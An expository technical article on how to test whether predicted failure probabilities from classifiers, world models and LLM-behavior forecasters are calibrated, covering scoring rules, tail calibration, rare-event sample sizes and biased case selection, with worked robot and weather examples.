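# Calibration of predicted failure probabilities in learned models

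## What it means for a predicted probability of failure to be calibrated

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often the predicted events happen. A failure probability is the chance a model assigns to a specified harmful outcome, given a situation and usually an action. The outcome might be that a car leaves the road in the next two seconds, or that a chatbot answers a question with instructions for a poison. Failure probabilities are calibrated if about 5% of the cases assigned a probability of 5% end in the outcome, and likewise for every other value the model assigns. Statisticians and meteorologists have studied this property for about 75 years. Machine learning researchers took it up later, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) identified 82 ways of measuring it, with about ten new ones appearing each year.

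### Where the number comes from

The most direct source of a failure probability is a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into classes and gives each class a score between 0 and 1. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) built classifiers for cars that steer by camera. Their predictor takes the most recent images and steering commands and outputs the probability that the car will still be on the track a set number of frames later. One minus that number is the failure probability. Some versions compute the probability directly from the images, while others compute it from a forecast of what is coming. Training pulls the output towards the frequencies in the training data, which can differ substantially from those on the track. Mao and colleagues trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so the raw output fits a setting where half of all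 cases fail, and they recalibrated it afterwards on separate data.

Another source of failure probabilities is a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, usually given a candidate action. World models mostly serve planners, procedures that compare candidate actions by their predicted results and pick the best. If a world model can generate several futures for the same action, the share that end in harm is a failure probability. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight futures per plan in simulated tasks, including one where an agent chooses whether to cross thin ice. At one moment on the ice, two of the eight futures showed a fall, giving a probability of 0.25 when the real fall rate was 0.29. Eight draws allow only multiples of one eighth, so 0.25 was the nearest value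 available. If the true chance of a fall were only 1%, all eight futures would look safe about 92% of the time.

Many world models generate only one future per action, so the probability of failure can't be estimated as the share of futures that end in failure. Training by squared error makes that one future an average of the possible outcomes, and the average of crossing the ice and falling through it resembles neither. When Chowdhury and colleagues looked at moments just before a real fall, the single prediction typically registered as no fall. Weather services avoid this problem by running an ensemble of many forecasts from slightly different starting points. In *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026), for example, the probability of a weather category is the fraction of ensemble members that fall in it.

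The predicted probability can also describe another AI system. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, had an unreleased model write the next reply in each, and used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's "elicitation probability" as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. In *PredictaBoard* (2025), a separate model called an "assessor" takes a question and outputs the probability that a given language model will answer it validly. These forecasts need different tests because Williams and colleagues produce one rate per type of misbehavior, which they can compare with one later rate, whereas an assessor produces a probability for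 every question, so there is a long record of forecasts and outcomes.

### Calibration, bias and discrimination

Write p for the stated failure probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the failure happens and y = 0 if it does not. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the usual formal definition: a predictor is perfectly calibrated if

E[y | p = v] = v

for every value v that it outputs. No single case can confirm or refute this, since a case either fails or does not. It takes a group. Where harm comes in degrees, there is also tail calibration, which Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define to cover both how often extreme outcomes occur and how severe they are.

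Bias is a systematic tendency to predict too much or too little of an outcome. The simplest check for it compares the average forecast with the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the whole population of cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses "calibration" broadly enough to include this check. In that sense, the forecasts on a chosen set of cases must add up to the number of events in the set. Ordinary calibration is stricter because it requires this within each group of cases that received the same forecast. If a model predicts a 0% chance of failure for half its cases and 2% for the other half, but 1% of each half fail, the model has no overall bias but is miscalibrated.

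Optimism is bias towards predicting safe or successful outcomes. For example, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that two leading driving models, conditioned on dashcam footage from just before real crashes, often generated a future with no crash. The recordings used to train such models almost always end safely, so the models had hardly any examples of crashes.

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher failure probabilities to cases that fail than to cases that do not. The common measure is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so dividing every forecast by ten does not change the area.

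### Scores

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. Two of them dominate the literature, and for both a lower value is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The Brier score is proper. If the true chance of failure is q and the forecaster states x, the expected penalty is q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x², which equals (x − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only at x = q, so stating the true chance minimizes the expected penalty. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty grows without limit as the stated probability of an event that then happens approaches zero, while the Brier penalty for one case cannot exceed 1. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the forecast was on the right side of 50%, gives the forecaster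 no incentive to state q exactly. If the true chance is 2%, forecasts of 0% and 40% have the same expected accuracy.

Binned calibration error, which most papers call expected calibration error, measures calibration alone. It sorts the forecasts into K bins, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compares the average forecast fₖ in each bin with the observed frequency oₖ:

Binned calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ/N) |oₖ − fₖ|

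where nₖ is the number of cases in bin k. Averaging has a cost. Errors in opposite directions within a bin can cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out, and a large gap in a thinly filled bin barely moves the total. For risk-averse uses, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin.

### A forecaster who is calibrated and useless

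*On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of a town where it rains exactly every other day. A forecaster who always predicts a 50% chance of rain passes the test of overall calibration, and so does one who predicts either 0% or 100% each day and is always right.

Suppose cars approach a crossing 10,000 times and 100 of the approaches end in a collision, a base rate of 1%. A parked van blocks the view on 1,000 approaches, and 91 of the collisions happen on those. The other nine happen on the 9,000 approaches without the van. A constant forecaster predicts 1% every time. An informed forecaster predicts 9.1% when the van is there and 0.1% when it is not. An optimistic forecaster predicts a tenth of the correct probability in each situation, 0.91% with the van and 0.01% without it.

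| Forecaster | Stated failure probability | Binned calibration error | Area under ROC curve | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| Informed | 9.1% or 0.1% | 0 | 0.91 | 0.0092 | 0.038 |
| Optimistic | 0.91% or 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.91 | 0.0098 | 0.052 |

The constant forecaster has no calibration error, just like the informed forecaster, but its forecasts can't tell a driver when to slow down. The area under the curve is the same for the informed forecaster and the optimistic one, who understates every danger tenfold. A test of failure probabilities therefore has to measure both calibration and discrimination. The maximum calibration error would help here, because the optimistic forecaster's gap on the van approaches is 8.2 percentage points, but only if that forecaster's two probabilities fall in different bins. With ten equal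 bins, both fall in the lowest one, and the largest gap shrinks to 0.9 points.

Proper scores mix the two properties, and it is possible to take them apart again. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, write the average score as

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

where uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. For the Brier score and a base rate b that is b(1 − b). A Brier score means little without this figure beside it. In one of the simulated reaching tasks of Chowdhury and colleagues, 2.3% of the risky moments ended in irreversible failure, so always saying 2.3% would score about 0.022. The share of sampled futures scored 0.019. The single predicted future scored 0.038, worse than the constant, even though its area under the curve was 0.71 and it did carry some information about which moments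 were dangerous.

Small samples can make the better forecaster look worse. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Giving five front-runners 10% each and the rest 0.5% is far more useful, but the observed frequency for the front-runners in one conclave can only be 20%, if one of them wins, or 0%. It would take many conclaves to find out whether 10% was right, and evaluators face much the same problem with rare failures.

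### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the quantities behind the binned error, with predicted probability on the horizontal axis, observed frequency on the vertical axis, and one point per bin. Lane recommends placing each point at the average forecast in its bin, because the midpoint is misleading when forecasts cluster at one end. Calibrated forecasts lie near the diagonal. For failure probabilities, a point above the diagonal means that failures happened more often than predicted, so the forecasts were too optimistic, and a point below it means that failures happened less often than predicted. The common label "overconfident" is best avoided here because a model can be overconfident of safety or of failure. A long flat stretch means that failures were about equally frequent across a range of forecasts, a sign of weak discrimination.

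Dimitriadis and colleagues examined rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. When 9 to 20 members predicted rain, a stated chance of 17% to 38%, it rained 12.5% of the time. When 21 to 42 members did, a stated chance of 40% to 81%, it rained 48% of the time. The calibration curve is two flat steps, mostly below the diagonal, which means the forecasts mostly overstated the chance of rain. The ensemble's Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast at the base rate would have scored.

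The shape of a reliability diagram depends on the bins. For another forecast at Niamey, choosing 9, 10 or 11 bins produced drastically different diagrams from the same data, which is why Dimitriadis and colleagues replace hand-picked bins with an algorithm that finds them. When events are rare, nearly all the forecasts are close to zero, so the upper bins are almost empty. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) therefore merges sparse bins, up to a maximum width. When the forecast is a share of sampled futures, having few samples can be enough to tilt the curve, even if each sample is realistic, as *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) explains.

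### Two senses of "honest about danger"

When people ask whether a model is honest about danger, they may be asking whether its predicted probabilities of failure match how often failures occur, which is calibration. They may instead be asking whether anything has shaped those probabilities to bring about some result, such as winning a prize or getting an action approved.

Human forecasting contests show how the second kind of honesty fails. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who deliberately chose answers that raised the chance of winning but made each one less accurate. This works because many questions depend on the same event. If half of them depend on an election, a contestant who treats one result as certain will do very badly half the time and may well come first the other half. A prize for first place therefore rewards gambling, even if the answers are scored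 with a proper scoring rule, which rewards true beliefs on average.

A predictor can have either kind of honesty without the other. The driving models that miss crashes misjudge danger because of their data, and there is no sign that anything shaped their output towards a goal. The contestant whose gamble paid off made strategic forecasts that matched events for one season. Calibration tests can detect shaping only where it causes errors in the cases tested, which is one reason people are interested in formal arguments about non-strategic predictors.

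### Why planners and safety checks depend on the level

A safety check usually compares the predicted probability with a threshold. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (2025), a robot aligning a tool switches to a recovery routine once its predicted chance of success drops below a set value. If the predictor overestimates that chance, the robot switches late or not at all.

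A planner weighs the predicted probability of failure against other factors, such as path length. In the ice example of Chowdhury and colleagues, the direct path takes 10 steps, the detour takes 20, and a fall uses up the whole episode of 50. If the probability of a fall is p, the direct path takes 10(1 − p) + 50p = 10 + 40p steps on average, so the detour is better whenever p exceeds 0.25. The true probability in the example is 0.5, so the direct path takes 30 steps on average. If a model predicted 0.2, the planner would calculate an average of 18 steps and cross the ice. It would make this mistake even if the model ranked every patch of ice correctly by danger.

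Höltgen proves that acting on such sums is safe if the forecasts are calibrated within each group of cases that have the same stakes. The expected total then equals the total that actually results, so the option with the better expectation is better. The forecasts must be calibrated in this way for both options being compared, including the one that is not chosen. Good calibration on ordinary driving does not guarantee this. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the search itself makes the problem worse, because a planner that looks for the best predicted result tends to favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

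## Why a good average score can hide errors about danger

Suppose a delivery robot makes 100,000 trips. It has a 0.1% chance of falling over on each of 99,000 ordinary trips and a 30% chance on each of 1,000 icy trips. On average, it falls 99 times on the ordinary trips and 300 times on the icy ones, or 399 times in all, so the base rate is 0.399%. About three quarters of the falls happen on the icy trips, which are only 1% of the total.

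A correct model predicts 0.1% for the ordinary trips and 30% for the icy ones. An optimistic model also predicts 0.1% for the ordinary trips but only 3% for the icy ones. A constant model predicts 0.399% for every trip.

| Model | Accuracy at 50% threshold | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Binned calibration error | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.6% | 0.00309 | 0.0139 | 0 | 0.87 |
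| Optimistic | 99.6% | 0.00382 | 0.0186 | 0.0027 | 0.87 |
| Constant | 99.6% | 0.00397 | 0.0260 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the robot refuses every trip with a predicted chance of falling above 10%, using the correct model prevents all 300 icy falls, but the robot also refuses 700 trips that would have gone well. Using the optimistic model or the constant one prevents none of the icy falls.

### Why the scores barely move

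The three models have identical accuracy because none of them ever forecasts more than a 50% chance of a fall. Each is therefore scored as predicting a safe trip every time and is wrong on the 399 trips that end in a fall.

Under the Brier score, a forecast that is off by ε raises the expected penalty by only ε², however rare the outcome, as Hoessly (2025) stresses in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. On an icy trip, the optimistic model is off by 0.27, which adds 0.0729 to the expected penalty. Only one trip in a hundred is icy, so the average rises by 0.000729.

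A far less dangerous mistake can worsen the Brier score by almost exactly as much. A model that predicts 30% for the icy trips and 2.8% for the ordinary ones has a Brier score of 0.00381. Its forecasts imply about 2,800 falls on ordinary trips, where only 99 happen, but using them would keep the robot off the ice. At very low probabilities, a forecast of zero can even get a better expected Brier score than a nonzero forecast. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, zero scores better on average than 1 in 400, as Jewson points out in *The problem with the Brier score*.

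A gap of 27 percentage points on 1% of the trips adds only 0.0027 to the binned calibration error. Finer bins would not change that total, because the model is exactly right about ordinary trips. A good method can score much worse on this measure than the constant model, which has no calibration error. In the experiments of *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate groups of classifiers, a method that came second overall was one of the worst on binned calibration error.

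In a real test there is no correct model to compare with, so an evaluator would see only the 0.00382. The usual substitute is the constant forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the model) / (Brier score of the constant forecast)

This gives 22% for the correct model and 4% for the optimistic one. Published models can score about as low. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a radiology system whose classifier has a seemingly strong Brier score of 0.045 and calibration error of 0.018. A constant forecast equal to each finding's frequency would have had a Brier score of 0.047, so the classifier is only about 4% better. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score for participants in the UK Biobank health study, has a Brier score of 0.021 against 0.022 for the constant forecast, and a skill score of 6.8%.

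A low skill score doesn't prove that a model understates danger. Hoessly simulated osteoporosis forecasts that gave each person's exact risk, and they typically beat the constant forecast by only about 0.01. When people's true risks are close together, even knowing them exactly improves little on the constant forecast.

Comparing Brier scores between different tasks is even riskier. In the same simulations, forecasts that overstated everyone's risk of osteoporosis by ten percentage points had a median score of 0.064, while perfect forecasts of who smokes had a median of 0.168. The osteoporosis forecasts had the lower, and so better, score because osteoporosis is rarer, at 7% compared with 26% for smoking. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and 0.0099 for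 one that happens 1% of the time. Forecasts of the rare event can therefore have a much lower Brier score even if they are just as miscalibrated.

A model can also become more useful while its average calibration error gets worse. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients and refer the least certain cases to a doctor. When they gave rare conditions more weight in training, one model's binned calibration error more than doubled, but its area under the ROC curve for the cases it did not refer, averaged over referral rates, rose from 0.705 to 0.764. The results varied widely between conditions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

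### What no proper scoring rule can guarantee

A forecast of whether a robot will fall is a single probability, but a forecast of the repair bill is a probability distribution, because the damage can range from a scratch to a wrecked robot. The largest bills are in the distribution's tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. Under any such rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. The result requires only that some distribution with a heavier tail than the true one exists.

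The proof works by mixing. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail, which means that the chance of an extreme outcome under F, divided by the chance under G, grows without limit. Then give F a small weight λ:

H = λF + (1 − λ)G

However small λ is, H overstates sufficiently extreme outcomes by any factor one cares to name, because far enough out λF dwarfs G. To see what happens to the score, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of forecast P when Q is the truth, with lower values better. If H were the truth, a proper rule could not give G a better expected score than H. Splitting that expectation into its two parts gives

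λS(H, F) + (1 − λ)S(H, G) ≤ λS(G, F) + (1 − λ)S(G, G)

Propriety also means that S(H, F) is at least S(F, F). Putting that in and rearranging gives

S(H, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The bracket does not depend on λ, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero with λ, while the tail of H stays wrong.

For example, suppose the repair bill, in thousands of dollars, exceeds x with probability e^(−x), while the heavier-tailed F gives 1/(1 + x)². With λ = 0.001, the mixture puts the chance of a bill above $20,000 at about 2 in a million, when the true chance is 2 in a billion. The most common score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, which *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes as the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most z", integrated over all values of z. The true distribution has an expected score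 of 0.5 here, and the mixture's is worse by only 0.00000003.

In this example the forecaster overstates the danger, but the continuous ranked probability score gives the same penalty when the roles are reversed. If the mixture were the truth and a forecaster left out its rare, heavy component, the forecast would understate the chance of a $20,000 bill about a thousandfold, and its score would be worse by the same 0.00000003.

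A strictly proper rule still gives the true distribution the better expected score, so unlimited data would reveal the difference, but the theorem rules out any guaranteed margin. Brehmer and Strokorb also note that people often want to know something less extreme than the tail's behavior at infinity, and scoring rules handle that better. An example is a high quantile, such as the bill that only one trip in 1,000 exceeds. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which argues for judging such models by proper scores, lists among its limitations that small differences in score need not mean similar tails.

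Giving more weight to large outcomes does not avoid this result, because the commonly used weighted scores are also proper scoring rules. Allen and colleagues considered applying many scoring rules at once and taking the largest gap in score between the forecast and the truth. They proved that if this gap is at least some fixed size for every forecast with a heavier tail than the truth, then it is infinite for every forecast with a lighter tail. The collection of rules therefore could not rank a forecast whose tail is slightly too light against one whose tail is far too light.

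In *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) take only the largest observations, divide each by a high threshold taken from the data, and score each forecast by how well its implied tail fits these ratios. As the sample grows, the threshold rises, and the score can then separate tails that shrink at different rates. They used it to rank five models of injury claims from American car insurance. The method works for heavy tails, but it does not test how often outcomes cross the threshold, because it uses only ratios above it.

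### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues' own proposal is to test the frequency and the severity of extreme outcomes separately, and then together. Take the repair bills again, with a threshold t of $10,000. The frequency test compares the number of bills above the threshold with the number that the forecasts implied:

Occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / Σ (forecast probability of exceeding t)

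A ratio of 1 means that the forecasts matched how often the threshold was crossed, and a ratio above 1 means that they understated it. The same ratio can be calculated for the falls. The optimistic model predicts 99 + 30 = 129 falls, but 399 happen, so its ratio is 399/129, or about 3.1.

The severity test looks only at the bills that did exceed the threshold. For each of them, with y the actual bill and F(y) the forecast probability of a bill no higher than y, it computes

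z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

For a bill above the threshold t, z is the probability that the forecast gave to a bill no higher than the actual one, given that the bill exceeds t. For example, if t is $10,000 and the forecast gave bills over t a 90% chance of staying below $15,000, a bill of $15,000 has z = 0.9. When the forecasts are right, z values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them lie below 0.1 and half below 0.5. If they cluster near 1, extreme bills are larger than the forecasts implied, and the forecast tail is too light.

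A forecaster can pass the severity test and still be badly wrong about frequency. Suppose a forecaster gives every bill above the $10,000 threshold a tenth of its true probability. The relative chances of $12,000 and $20,000 bills are still exactly right, so the values of z are spread evenly, but bills over $10,000 turn up ten times as often as predicted.

To show the opposite failure, Allen and colleagues invented a "misinformed forecaster". Each case has a rate Δ₁ drawn from a gamma distribution, and its outcome exceeds x with probability e^(−Δ₁x), so a low rate makes large outcomes more likely. The forecaster uses the right formula with a different rate, Δ₂, drawn independently from the same gamma distribution, so its forecasts carry no information about the individual case. Since the two rates have the same distribution, the average forecast probability of exceeding any threshold is exactly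 right, and the occurrence ratio approaches 1 in a large sample.

The severity test reveals the problem because an extreme outcome usually means that Δ₁ was close to zero, but there is no reason for Δ₂ to be. If the gamma distribution has mean 1 and variance 1/4, about one outcome in 1,300 exceeds 20. Those outcomes exceed 20 by 8 on average, but the forecaster expected an average excess of only 1.3. As the threshold rises, nearly all the values of z move towards 1.

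The diagnostic plot combines the two tests. For each u between 0 and 1 it shows

R(u) = (number of outcomes above t with z ≤ u) / Σ (forecast probability of exceeding t)

For good forecasts, the curve follows the diagonal. Its height at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio, so a curve that ends at 2 means twice as many outcomes crossed the threshold as the forecasts implied. A curve that sags below the diagonal and rises sharply at the end means the forecasts' tail is too light. Analysts draw the curve for several increasing thresholds t, because the formal definition of tail calibration requires it to approach the diagonal as t approaches the largest possible outcome. With real data, the threshold has to be high enough to count as extreme but low enough to leave some outcomes above it.

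A forecaster can pass the usual calibration test for whole distributions and still misjudge the probability of extreme outcomes. The test checks that F(y), the predicted probability of an outcome no higher than the actual outcome y, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster tosses a coin each time and predicts either an even spread from −1 to 1 or an even spread from 0 to 2. The two errors cancel exactly in the test, so the forecaster passes. But the average predicted probability of an outcome above 0.9 is 30%, three times the true 10%.

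Even the plot can hide an error when it pools all the cases. The constant model of the robot's falls has an occurrence ratio of 1, because it predicts 399 falls and 399 happen. But the ratio is 0.25 for ordinary trips and 75 for trips on ice. Allen and colleagues recommend drawing the plot separately for groups of cases defined by what was known beforehand. They also construct a forecaster that passes the pooled test but predicts outcomes less severe than the real ones within such groups.

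### A case study on rain

Allen and colleagues applied these tests to one-day-ahead precipitation forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, using 81,548 pairs of forecast and measurement. They set thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles, so only about 400 measurements were above 15 mm.

The study compared four kinds of forecast. The raw forecast was the 51-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which gives a probability of zero to any amount that none of its members reaches. A smoothed version replaced the 51 values with a logistic distribution, a continuous curve, with the same mean and spread. The other two used a mean and spread corrected with 20 years of past forecasts. One of these kept the logistic distribution, and the other used the generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a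 heavier tail.

The raw ensemble was badly calibrated in the tail, and increasingly so at higher thresholds. Smoothing improved the tail but seemed to make overall calibration worse. The corrected logistic forecasts were much more reliable overall and would have passed ordinary checks, but their tail was clearly too light. In the plots, the extreme value version did well both overall and in the tail. Yet the logistic version was about 1% better on the continuous ranked probability score, so anyone choosing between the two by average score would have picked the forecast that understates heavy rain.

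The success of the extreme value version is less certain than the failure of the logistic one. Allen and colleagues also ran formal tests, which give a p-value, the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the forecasts are right. All the other methods had p-values of practically zero on both tests at 10 and 15 mm. The extreme value version had these:

| Threshold | p-value for occurrence | p-value for severity |
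|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At the usual 5% level, the extreme value version fails one of the two tests at every threshold. The tests may be too strict, because they treat all the measurements as independent, although one storm can bring rain to many stations on the same day. But when Allen and colleagues replaced the fixed thresholds with an extreme value of the local climate at each station, the occurrence forecasts became more reliable, while the severity test still showed tails that were too light, even after correction. How well the extreme value version handles the worst rain therefore depends on how "extreme" is defined. Researchers have since begun to train forecasting models directly for tail calibration, as in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025).

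### How many failures a test needs

Every test of rare outcomes depends on how many of them occur, and sometimes none do. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets out for small medical trials:

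upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which medical researchers call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now expect companies to use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and adds that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly researchers looked.

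To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. The limit applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If the robot completed 100,000 trips without falling, the limit for that mix would be 3 in 100,000, but if only ten of those trips were on ice, the limit for icy trips would be 26%.

Testing a predicted failure probability against an alternative requires enough cases for failures to occur. Suppose a model predicts a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for each of 30,000 cases, and the tester suspects that the true figure is 3 in 10,000. The expected number of failures is three if the model is right and nine if the tester is. The actual count varies by chance, approximately following the Poisson distribution, so the tester has to choose how many failures would justify rejecting the model. Rejecting at six or more would reject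 a correct model 8.4% of the time. Rejecting at seven or more lowers that to 3.4%, but a model that understates the danger threefold would still pass 21% of the time.

| Cases | Failures expected if the model is right | Failures expected if the true rate is three times higher | Reject at | Chance of rejecting a correct model | Chance of catching the understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 4 or more | 1.9% | 35% |
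| 30,000 | 3 | 9 | 7 or more | 3.4% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 30 | 16 or more | 4.9% | 99.8% |

Large errors about fairly likely failures are much easier to catch if the tester groups cases by forecast. The optimistic model predicts a 3% chance of a fall on ice, when the true rate is 30%. Ten icy trips are enough for a useful test, because the chance of two or more falls would be only 3.5% if the model were right but is 85% at the true rate. An ordinary sample of about 1,000 trips would include ten icy ones, but the average scores for that sample would show little sign of the error.

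These figures assume independent cases. Thirty thousand video frames from a few drives contain far less evidence than 30,000 frames from separate drives, because whatever makes one frame dangerous usually affects the next one too.

Small probabilities cause the same difficulty for models that estimate them by sampling futures. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models that simulate how a patient's health record might continue, gives the example of an outcome with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. With 100 simulated futures per patient, someone at ten times the average risk gets a higher estimate than an average patient only 9.4% of the time. Most of the time, neither patient's simulations contain the outcome, so both get an estimate of zero.

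## How the choice of cases distorts the test

Even a very large test can mislead if its cases are badly chosen. A review that looks only at accidents makes a well-calibrated model seem to underestimate the probability of failure. A test on logged actions can miss that a model underestimates this probability for the actions a planner picks. A deliberate search for failures finds dangerous cases, but the number it finds doesn't show how often they occur.

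### Looking only at the failures

Suppose an investigator examines only the 399 trips on which the delivery robot fell. The model, whose forecasts were exactly right, had predicted a 30% chance of a fall on 300 of them and 0.1% on the other 99, an average of about 23%. Because all of these trips ended in a fall, the model wrongly appears to have understated the danger more than fourfold.

| Forecaster | Average forecast on the 399 falls | Brier score on the 399 falls | Brier score on all 100,000 trips |
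|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22.6% | 0.62 | 0.0031 |
| Optimistic | 2.3% | 0.96 | 0.0038 |
| Constant | 0.4% | 0.99 | 0.0040 |
| Always predicts a fall | 100% | 0 | 0.996 |

A forecaster who predicts a fall on every trip scores perfectly when only the falls are checked, but very poorly over all trips. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters benefit from always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. One of their examples is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012, after a trial over their failure to warn the public, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The Supreme Court in Rome acquitted the scientists in 2015.

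The average forecast on the failures has a simple form when the forecasts p are calibrated. A case with twice the forecast is twice as likely to end up among the failures, so

average forecast on the failures = E[p²] / E[p]

This equals 100% only if every forecast is either 0% or 100%. The 23% in the robot example therefore reflects how hard the falls are to predict. A low average forecast on the failures could also mean that the model underestimates the risk of failure, and it is impossible to tell which from the failures alone.

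Giving failures extra weight, without dropping the safe cases, causes a milder version of the problem. If a failure counts w times as much as a safe outcome and the true chance of failure is q, the expected Brier penalty for stating x is wq(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x². This is lowest at

x = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 10 and a true failure probability of 3%, the forecaster does best by stating 24%. Ignoring the safe cases is the limit as w grows without bound, where the best forecast is 100% whatever the true probability.

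Lerch and colleagues showed the same effect for forecasts of a quantity. In their simulation, each outcome was the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that nobody could. A perfect forecaster used the knowable part correctly. An uninformed forecaster always gave the overall distribution of outcomes. An "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added a large constant to every forecast. The table gives their continuous ranked probability scores, where lower is better.

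| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only the largest 5% of outcomes | All outcomes, weighted towards high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster on the largest outcomes but much worse on the rest. This effect weakens as outcomes become more predictable. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of the outcome large enough, the perfect forecaster scored better even on the extreme outcomes. Accidents are usually hard to predict, so a review of accidents is likely to favor extreme forecasts.

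The last column of the table uses a proper weighted score. It evaluates only the part of each forecast that concerns high values, but it includes every case, so the extremist is penalized whenever no disaster happens. This score ranks the three forecasters correctly, though it barely separates the perfect one from the uninformed one. Lerch and colleagues found another weakness of such scores when they tested how often various scores could tell a true normal distribution from a rival with heavier tails. For thresholds far out in the tail, the ordinary logarithmic score did so much more often than the weighted scores. Neyman and Pearson proved that when one of two forecasts is the truth, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods over all the data, and the logarithmic score comes close to doing that.

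A simpler remedy is to group cases by what the model predicted. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains why with a supermarket whose sales forecasts are all correct, though actual sales vary by chance around the predicted rates. If an analyst groups the products by how many were sold, the forecasts look biased. Every product that sold nothing had a predicted rate above zero, so its forecast looks too high. The best sellers tend to be products that sold more than predicted by chance, so their forecasts look too low. If the analyst groups the products by predicted rate instead, average sales match the prediction in every group.

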